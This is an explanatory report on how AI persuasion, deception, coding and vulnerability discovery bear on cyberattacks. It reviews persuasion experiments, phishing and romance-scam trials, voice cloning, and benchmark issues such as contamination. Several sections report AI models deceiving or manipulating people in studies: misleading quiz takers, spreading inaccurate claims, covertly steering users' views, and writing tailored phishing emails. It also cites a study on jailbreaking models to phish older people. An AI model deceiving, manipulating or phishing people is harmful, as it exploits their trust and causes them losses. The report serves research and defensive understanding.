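# AI capabilities that matter for cybersecurity since late 2023: persuasion, deception, coding and the discovery of unknown software flaws

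## What an attack on a computer system needs, and where AI can help

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into a computer system, or to stop it from working, against the wishes of the people who run it. The attackers may be criminals who want money, foreign intelligence services, business rivals, political activists or an organisation's staff. For most of the history of computing, a serious attack needed skilled people to research the victim, write a message that would fool an employee, and write the code. The most ambitious attacks also needed somebody who could find a flaw in widely used software that its makers had missed.

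Since late 2023, AI systems have taken on more of the work involved in attacking computer systems. Most of them are large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text and code to produce text and code in reply. Four of their abilities directly affect security. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or intends by communicating with them, truthfully or not. Deception means systematically causing false beliefs in someone in a way that serves a goal. Coding is writing software. Vulnerability discovery is finding flaws in software, especially previously unknown ones. Coding and vulnerability discovery are as useful to defenders as to attackers, so the overall effect is hard to judge.

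### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of stages. The attacker has to get through all of them, so the defender can stop the attack at any stage. The best-known version, from the American defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes four. In practice, the attacker has to choose a target, get in, move through the network and reach the goal.

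Choosing a target can take minutes or months. Someone who sends the same fraudulent email to a million addresses does not care who answers, but an attacker with one company in mind first reads extensively, including staff profiles on social media, technical forums where an employee has revealed too much, and public records of the company's internet addresses. The ability to read and summarise a lot of text quickly helps with this research, called reconnaissance, and language models had that ability early.

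An attacker can get into a computer system through a person or through a flaw in software. Getting in by inducing someone to act is called social engineering, and it relies on persuasion and deception. Its most common form is phishing. For example, an accounts clerk receives an email that appears to come from her director, asking her to log in and approve an urgent invoice, but the login page is a fake that records her password. Spear-phishing is phishing aimed at a chosen individual. Getting in through a software flaw relies on vulnerability discovery and coding. Neither route always takes much skill. The NCSC points out that an easily guessed password needs very little technical ability to exploit.

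The first computer an attacker reaches often holds little of value. So the attacker poses as the owner of a stolen account, looks for other machines that the account can open and tries to obtain an administrator's rights, without setting off the monitoring. This stage, called lateral movement, takes coding, some deception and the ability to carry out a long plan. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, still listed basic failures here: AI systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and could not recover from simple errors without human help. A model's time horizon, the length of task it can finish alone, therefore matters as much at this stage as its knowledge of hacking.

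An attacker's final step depends on the motive. The attacker may copy out confidential data (exfiltration), redirect payments, encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom, or just cause damage. Most of the files on a company's servers are worthless to a data thief, so software that can skim thousands of documents and pick out the valuable ones helps.

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, forecasts how much AI would help different attackers over the following two years. The table below converts its wording to numbers: 0 for no gain, 1 for a minimal gain, 2 for a moderate gain, 3 for unqualified "uplift" and 4 for a significant gain. Novices start from a low base in fooling people and making tools.

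| What the attacker is doing | Novice criminals and activists | Organised crime and other capable states | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Fooling people and obtaining passwords | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Making malware and exploits | 2 | 1 | Possibly 3 |
| Moving through the network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying out data | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The NCSC expected the largest gains in fooling people, and expected work on software flaws to keep relying on human experts. But little more than a year later, in its May 2025 report *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, it wrote that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from AI-assisted research into vulnerabilities and ways of exploiting them.

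AI's help matters most at the stages of an attack that demand the most time, money or expertise. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger is AI making stages that used to be slow, expensive or reserved for experts much easier. For example, discovering a flaw unknown to a program's makers can take an expert months. Removing those months would let groups try attacks they could never have afforded, while slightly speeding up an easy stage would change little. The team drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks, and concluded in early 2025 that AI was mostly adding speed and scale to things attackers could already do. *SoK* (August 2026), a review of AI threats to critical infrastructure, similarly reports that AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs, but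 that the attacker still has to have access to the target, check that things work and exercise judgement.

### Flaws, fixes and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. It is like a defect in a model of front-door lock that makes it spring open if you lift the handle a certain way. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to take control of a system, crash it or read data from it. Someone who hears about the lock's defect may still be unable to open the door every time, and in software it can take a lot of work to turn a known vulnerability into a reliable exploit.

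A zero-day is a flaw that the software's vendor doesn't know about, so no fix exists when somebody finds it. Once the vendor has disclosed the flaw and released a patch, it becomes an N-day, and attackers look for systems whose owners haven't installed the patch, of which there are always many. The NCSC estimated in 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use by attackers had shrunk to days. Zero-days are scarcer and more expensive; in 2016 the NCSC put their market price at hundreds of thousands of pounds.

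A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry has its own number, so a software company and its customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. Researchers also use listed flaws to test whether a model can find them again.

Fuzzing, the older automatic way of finding software flaws, feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. Basic fuzzing requires no understanding of the code, whereas a language model can read the code and reason about where the programmer probably made a mistake. Researchers can combine the two methods.

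### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, with little or no human input. It might run a command, read the output and decide what to do next. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a way of working.

Scaffolds measurably affect how well a model performs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, put two weeks of concentrated work into the scaffold of one leading model. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, this raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points without changing the model. AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computing budget that an unimproved one needed. A published score therefore reflects both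 the model and its scaffold, and someone else may later get better results from the same model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run the model without the developer's supervision. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious use and shut down accounts, but neither safeguard applies to an attacker running an open-weight model on a private machine.

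### Why one ability serves both sides

Finding a software flaw takes the same work whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. For example, an agent might discover that a certain file crashes a popular video player in a way that could let whoever made the file take control of the computer. The agent's report could help a developer write a fix or a criminal write an exploit.

*Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) describes pairs of offensive and defensive skills along the attack chain. Scanning a network helps an attacker find a way in and an administrator find what is exposed. Automatic exploit building helps attackers, but defenders who can reproduce an exploit can also check that a fix stops it. The two skills are less closely matched when an attack targets people. The defensive counterpart to a persuasive phishing email is a filter that catches it, and a model could be much better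 at writing such emails than at detecting them.

Even when attackers and defenders need the same skill, defenders have more work left to do. An attacker needs one usable flaw on one worthwhile system. The defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else and get it installed everywhere. Publishing the fix also gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was. The shared skill makes it hard for AI companies to decide what their models should refuse. A model that refuses every question about software flaws also refuses to help the people trying to repair them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Some developers have responded by restricting certain products to organisations they have vetted.

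### Why late 2023

This report starts in late 2023 mostly because AISI began testing models that November, the same month world leaders met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks of AI. AISI's results include scores on one subject over two years, and it is rare in this field to have such a record from a single body.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its cyber tasks by the human experience they require, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert, which means at least ten years in the field. In late 2023 the best models completed apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. This rose to just over 10% in early 2024 and about 50% in 2025, when AISI first tested a model that could complete at least one expert-level task. AISI's report defines "apprentice" as one to three years of professional experience in its glossary but less than one year in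 its summary, though this inconsistency does not affect the upward trend.

The 50% is a test result, not the chance that an AI attack succeeds. The UK government's announcement of the results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes them as "controlled tests, not real-world use". They also cover only models released by October 2025, and this field changes a lot in a year.

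### Three kinds of evidence

Claims about AI and hacking rest on test scores, results with real software or people, and real attacks. These kinds of evidence deserve different amounts of trust, for different reasons.

Test scores are the most plentiful evidence. The usual test is a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Such tests are repeatable and safe, but a good result on one may not carry over to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an AI system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one. Most tests also examine one skill at a time, and a model that does well when given a program's source code may do much worse without the code, which many attackers don't have.

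Test scores can also be inflated by contamination, which means that the answers were in the model's training data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends checking for this before anything else, because a strong score on a public test older than the model may measure recall. Hacking contests are especially exposed, since contestants often publish their solutions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a collection of 6,188 such write-ups, covering 4,610 problems from 543 contests, that researchers used to train hacking agents. Other tests reveal the answers in their own files. *OpenAnt* (2026) points out that file names in the Juliet Test Suite, a standard set of over 80,000 flawed code samples, give away the type of flaw, so a model could name it without reading the code.

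It is unclear how much this inflates scores, and the effect probably varies from test to test. *AICrypto* (2025), a study of models' cryptography skills, compared results on 85 contest problems that had official solutions online with results on 65 that did not. The models did no better on the first group and tended to do worse. That is reassuring, though the first group may have been harder. It is safer to write new problems after the model's training has ended, alter old ones so that a memorised solution fails, or keep the problems secret. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished challenges, and an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hardest.

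Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. In its 2025 report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) still recorded low success rates on the second and third steps of an attack on one of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December 2026, two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off had solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run. A better model could only match that result. Saturation can therefore hide improvement, as a poor scaffold can, whereas contamination makes a model look better than it is.

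If an agent finds a previously unreported flaw in real software, it cannot have copied the answer from a published solution. Google's agent Big Sleep found such a flaw in a widely used database engine. But companies choose which results to publish, and they have more reason to announce the flaws their models found than the false alarms or the cost. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, falls between a constructed test and real-world discovery. One system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with others that nobody had planted. For persuasion, the equivalent of a real-world result is an experiment in which researchers measure volunteers' opinions before and after a conversation with a model.

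Real attacks are the most important evidence because they involve defenders who fight back and targets that no researcher picked. They are also the hardest evidence to interpret, because the accounts come from victims, security firms and AI companies, who seldom establish how much the AI contributed. An increase in recorded attacks may be due to AI, or just to better detection. Attacks also don't necessarily increase as soon as more flaws are found. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the project behind Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, and that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

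## Persuasion: how far AI can change what people believe

### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion can be honest, as when a doctor talks a patient into giving up smoking, or dishonest, as when a salesman lies about a car's mileage. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons and leaves them free to weigh these. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper treats deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Engagement is different from all of these, because a chatbot can keep someone talking without changing her mind.

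Reading transcripts is not enough to tell how well an AI model manipulates people, so researchers also have to measure changes in what those people believe and do. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model had a hidden goal, and in some conversations it was also told to use particular manipulative techniques. It changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used those techniques did not consistently predict its success.

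### Measuring a change of mind

In the usual experiment, volunteers rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to a model that argues for the statement or to a control group that chats with a model about something neutral. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, a clear gap between the groups must come from the persuasion. If the first group then averages 58 and the control group 50, the effect is 8 percentage points.

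Instead of average agreement, some researchers report the share of people who support a policy. Both are given in percentage points, but a rise of 8 points in average agreement does not mean that 8 people in 100 changed sides. A few teams contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect is left.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) used this design in three experiments with 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. That figure counts completed surveys, so it may include some people more than once. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion 41%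 more than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The team then varied the models to see what made them more persuasive and how each change affected the accuracy of their claims.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher among identically tuned models |
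| Newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply with the best predicted effect (open-weight models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations (open-weight models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Information about the user | +0.4 | – |

Among open-weight models given identical conversational training, the larger ones were reliably more persuasive. This pattern did not hold among the companies' own models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger, and 8.6 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The two versions of GPT-4o seem to be the same size, so the difference between them must come from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

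Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training aimed directly at persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had almost no effect. It worked better to add a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply will shift the listener. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The largest reported gain from this kind of training was 51%. Commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points on average.

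The Llama result matters most for security because an 8-billion-parameter model is small enough for anyone to run privately on a good laptop.

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The team compared eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points. A bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced a shift of 8.3 points, and the paper reports the difference as a 27% gain from prompting. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the bare instruction.

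### Facts, true and false

Most of what raised persuasion also raised the number of checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. Lin and colleagues tested models on voters in the US, Canada and Poland and came to a similar view of the role of facts in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), published in *Nature* at the same time as the *Science* paper. After a brief chat, voters moved towards the candidate they liked less, even in the run-up to the 2024 American presidential election, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

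Many of the models' claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings closely tracked those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims above 50 out of 100. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, that share was 62% when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The 500 conversations that the researchers' analysis predicted would be most persuasive shifted opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations averaged 22 claims each, about 30% of which were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

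The evidence doesn't show that lies persuade better than the truth. When the team told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, a model pushed to produce more facts makes more false claims because it runs short of true ones.

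That makes the trade-off look partly avoidable for a developer who wants to avoid it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could talk people into conspiracy theories, but that an instruction to give only accurate information sharply reduced the effect. A fraudster would leave the instruction out, and it does not always work when included. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai wrote that the models in the *Nature* experiments spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". True claims can also mislead if the model leaves out inconvenient ones, as David Rand, a senior author of both December papers, told AIhub.

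### The dispute over personalization

The large political studies give little support to the common earlier fear that AI would persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each of them. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 people's details and found its tailored messages no more persuasive than its generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage from tailoring. The *Science* experiments tested three methods of tailoring, one of which gave the model the participant's own explanation of their opinion. Tailoring added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1.

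Other studies do find that personalization helps. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites work in which messages written to suit the reader's personality or values were more persuasive than generic ones, and an experiment in which GPT-4 outdid human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did consistently worse than either.

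Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers use the word "personalization". *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that they use it for several different things, such as signalling that a message is meant for the reader, giving her feedback about herself, or choosing content that fits her situation. Evidence from the largest samples suggests that personalizing arguments about policy has a small effect. That evidence is less relevant to phishing, where personal details such as a manager's name or an outstanding invoice make a false story believable rather than an argument stronger.

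### Against advertisements and human persuaders

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI models with political advertising. It reports two experiments, run in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A campaign video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a model raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the models shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video. That comparison is weaker because the video failed to play, so the researchers used a result from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of people.

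The models also won partly because they had more of each participant's time. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. However, an advertisement cannot easily get that much of a person's time.

Anthropic's Claude models came first overall and xAI's Grok last. Chen and colleagues reused the *Science* paper's best prompt, an instruction to supply facts, and found no overall benefit. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with many sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those that urged a concrete step, such as calling a state representative, were associated with larger shifts. These two findings are correlations, since nobody assigned the tactics at random. But the drop in GPT-5's score came from a randomized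 comparison, and it shows that a prompt that makes one model more persuasive can make another less persuasive.

Huang and Wang's review of 121 experiments, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns*, found that earlier AI systems changed attitudes about as well as people did. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gave human persuaders a stronger incentive by paying them a bonus for success. Participants took a ten-question quiz for money while a persuader in a chat window argued for the right or wrong answer. When arguing for the wrong answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 46% of the time and the humans 35%. Quiz takers got 70% of the questions right on their own, but only 55% when Claude was misleading them.

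Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points at the first quiz question and shrank by roughly a point with each question after that. People who caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer trusted it less afterwards. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was about as persuasive as the humans overall, though it was better at misleading people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, rather than with paid amateurs. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them, moved it by 6.9 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI and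 see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the AI was still more persuasive.

When the AI models were limited to human message length and speed, their advantage disappeared and they only tied with the coached debaters. The models normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The limited models kept people talking for as many turns as before, so the usual advantage did not come from engagement. It seems to come from the number of claims the models make, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when those claims were false.

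The same team tested whether the advantage extends to charitable donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the share donated by 6.6 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

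Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act also appear to be separate skills. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures, and the fact-heavy approach collected the fewest. A model's score on a test of changing opinions is therefore weak evidence of whether it can get someone to click a link, pay or hand over a password.

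### How fast the ability has grown

Since 2023, AI has gone from roughly matching people at persuasion to beating champions, which looks like fast progress. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which summarizes experiments by the Shanghai AI Lab, reports a strong link between a model's general ability and its success at persuasion.

The growth is much slower when measured in points of opinion. The *Science* paper estimates that a model with a hundred times the computing power of the leading ones would gain only 3.2 points, less than GPT-4o gained from under eight months of changes to its post-training. The best unmodified model in those experiments, which ended in May 2025, scored 11.8 points. The models that faced the debaters, in experiments that began in October 2025, averaged 13.9. Even that difference may partly reflect the choice of issues and the use of the fact-based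 prompt throughout.

The seven-model study doesn't settle whether newer models are more persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, were tested in separate experiments, and each shifted opinion by about 19 points. But Grok 4, which was tested in both, dropped from about 15 points to 12, so the change in design affected the scores and hides any difference between the two Claude models. None of these studies gave a 2023 model and a 2026 model the same test, and none found an increase like the one AISI recorded on apprentice-level hacking tasks.

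Whether the effects are levelling off depends on the measure. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a straight line fitted their data as well as a curve did, so they saw no ceiling. But the line rises by the same small amount for every tenfold increase in computing power, so each further gain of that size takes ten times as much computing power as the last. People's reading speed may also limit the effects, if much of AI's advantage comes from writing more. Post-training doesn't obviously need such large increases in computing power, and it is more likely to produce a sudden jump.

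### Paid participants and people who can walk away

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people paid to talk to a chatbot. Outside an experiment, most people would leave the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

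The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's views normally vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote, the open conversation would produce a swing of about 21 percentage points, and the quiet persuasion a swing of about 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the gap arises because the subject often didn't come up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to get it raised more often, 40% of the first group never saw a mention of basic income. But if the whole effect came from the 60% who did, it would still be only about 0.06 standard deviations, so passing remarks have little effect even when people see them. A related test supports this. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions,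 opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an argument. That reasoning is convincing for an assistant that has to stay useful and keep its persuasion unnoticed. But the experiments with paid participants still show how people respond once they engage, and politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain effects that last for months. Persuasion also doesn't have to be hidden in an assistant's answers, since political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

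But reaching people costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting the voter into a conversation, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is not dramatic, though the estimate predates the models that beat advertisements. It also assumes a campaign that must persuade thousands of people who have little interest in talking about politics. A criminal may need a reply from only one employee, whose job often includes replying to strangers.

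## Social engineering: getting people to act

### Why a click is not an opinion

Most social engineering relies on what victims already think they should do. A clerk who pays a fraudulent invoice usually already believed that her company should pay its suppliers, so the fraudster only had to convince her that one of them had sent the bill. The attacker usually poses as someone the victim would normally help or obey, gives a reason that fits the victim's job or life, and picks a moment when the request seems normal. Researchers call the invented story a pretext.

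The choice of pretext can greatly affect how many people click on a phishing email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which researchers sent eight versions of an imitation phishing email to 7,225 undergraduates. The average click rate was 13.3%, but the version that threatened students' course registration reached 37.3%. In another trial, with about 62,000 public-sector staff in the UK, signs of authority and urgency both raised the click rate, authority more than urgency.

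Skill at political persuasion doesn't automatically carry over to social engineering. The long, fact-filled messages that shifted opinions in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues would look odd coming from a supplier.

### Phishing trials

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent one of four kinds of phishing email to each of 101 people, who were recruited mostly around universities and told to expect targeted marketing emails. Ordinary spam, toned down until it got past the filters, had a click rate of 12%. An email by human experts got 54%, and so did emails that an AI tool researched and wrote without help. When a person checked and corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%. Studies from the year before had found that AI needed this human help to match experts.

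The AI's emails clearly did better than the spam, but it is much less certain that they did as well as the experts' emails. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates could differ by more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The experts also sent one general email to their whole group, while the AI tailored each message using what it found online about the recipient.

The 54% figure, based on about 25 people, has since been cited more widely. Microsoft has presented a 54% click rate for AI phishing, 4.5 times the usual rate, as a sign of how threats are evolving. That number almost certainly comes from the trial and not from Microsoft's own customers, because Microsoft (2025) cites the trial in its annual *Digital Defense Report* and 54% is 4.5 times the trial's 12%. The results appeared again in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*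 (2026), but they still describe models from 2024.

Click rates were lower in a much larger trial. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. The click rate was 4.1% for a standard email written by a person, 3.7% for a standard one written by AI, and 10.0% for emails that AI tailored to each recipient. It was 24.2% for emails by a researcher with expertise in phishing, who spent seven minutes on each of 100 people.

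The paper concludes that personalization raised the click rate by a factor of 2.7, while *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, one of the institutes involved, gives 2.4. Both figures are probably too high. The team could tailor emails only to people with some public information online, and those people were also more likely than the others to click on the standard emails. They clicked on 10.4% of the tailored emails that arrived, compared with 5.9% of the standard ones. Personalization therefore raised their click rate by a factor of about 1.8, which is still far more than chance would explain.

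Humans may not keep their lead over AI. Czybik and colleagues used small open-weight models, and a brief test with ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. None of the phishing trials described here used a model released in 2026, so nobody has published a field test comparing current models with a careful human.

More information about the target didn't always make phishing more effective. In the German trial, the people with the most public information clicked only 6.3% of the time, about half as often as the others. The models seem to have paraphrased the longer profiles in ways that made the personal details less distinct. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 American workers to rate AI-written phishing emails at four levels of personalization, each using more facts about the person's job and colleagues. Each extra level raised the odds that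 someone would say they'd click by 28%, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. As the emails became more personal, participants who wouldn't click also became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them, which is bad for an employer because deleting an email doesn't alert anyone else.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a trial in which 108 older volunteers in California were sent 268 AI-written emails. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% per email sent. The trial shows that such emails can fool older people, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI fools them more often than a human scammer would.

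### Long conversations and cloned voices

Some frauds depend on weeks of conversation. In romance-baiting, criminals build an emotional relationship with someone online and then steer the victim into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated the trust-building stage with 22 volunteers. Each volunteer texted two partners for a week, believing both were human, though one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

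The result is striking, but the sample was very small. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who did the texting as part of their normal work. The AI's replies were always attentive, and the volunteers sent it most of their messages. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps. The paper acknowledges that an experienced scammer might do better than these recruits.

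AI can also hold the conversation by phone. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment in voice phishing, or "vishing", in which an AI system called people who played a company's employees and had fictional secrets to protect. According to *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), such systems obtained sensitive information "at substantial rates". But people may guard an imaginary company's secrets less carefully than their own employer's.

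Copying a particular person's voice is a separate ability, and the evidence on how well AI does it is mixed. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, the typical listener judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real recordings of the same person and 11% for two different people with similar voices. Clones were less convincing in *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), where 1,290 listeners judged the clone and the real speaker to be different people in 41% of responses. That study used public figures' voices, and its clones may also have differed in quality. Neither experiment is much like a scam call, in which the listener hears only one voice and the caller has already said whose it is.

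### What the trials can't measure

Researchers can't ethically steal people's money or passwords, so these trials stop at a click, a disclosure of made-up data or the installation of a harmless app. They therefore don't measure how many clicks would have led to a loss.

The rules also affect who takes part and what they expect. The German university required a warning to all staff before the trial, which probably lowered the click rate. Its staff council insisted on anonymous results to protect employees from punishment, so the researchers couldn't find out who was most vulnerable. Gressel and colleagues kept the conversations platonic, banned links and calls, and monitored the chats for distress, none of which a real romance scammer does.

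Highly personal emails are especially hard to test. Francia and colleagues used a survey because a field trial would have meant sending deceptive messages about real colleagues to real workplaces. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also measured how suspicious people found AI-written emails rather than testing them on their intended targets, citing "substantial ethical concerns". People may act quite differently on a busy morning than they say they would when they know an email is part of a study.

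### What a response costs

The cost per response is the cost per message divided by the response rate. Czybik and colleagues spent about 3 cents on each tailored email, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending an email costs another cent. If 10.4% of recipients click, each click costs about 38 cents (4 ÷ 0.104).

The table below compares this with the alternatives, using the click rates for people with public information. The cost of a hand-written email is seven minutes' work at the average Russian or American hourly wage that Heiding and colleagues used. To estimate profit, they assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful fraud and that each fraud brings in $136, so a click is worth about $3.20.

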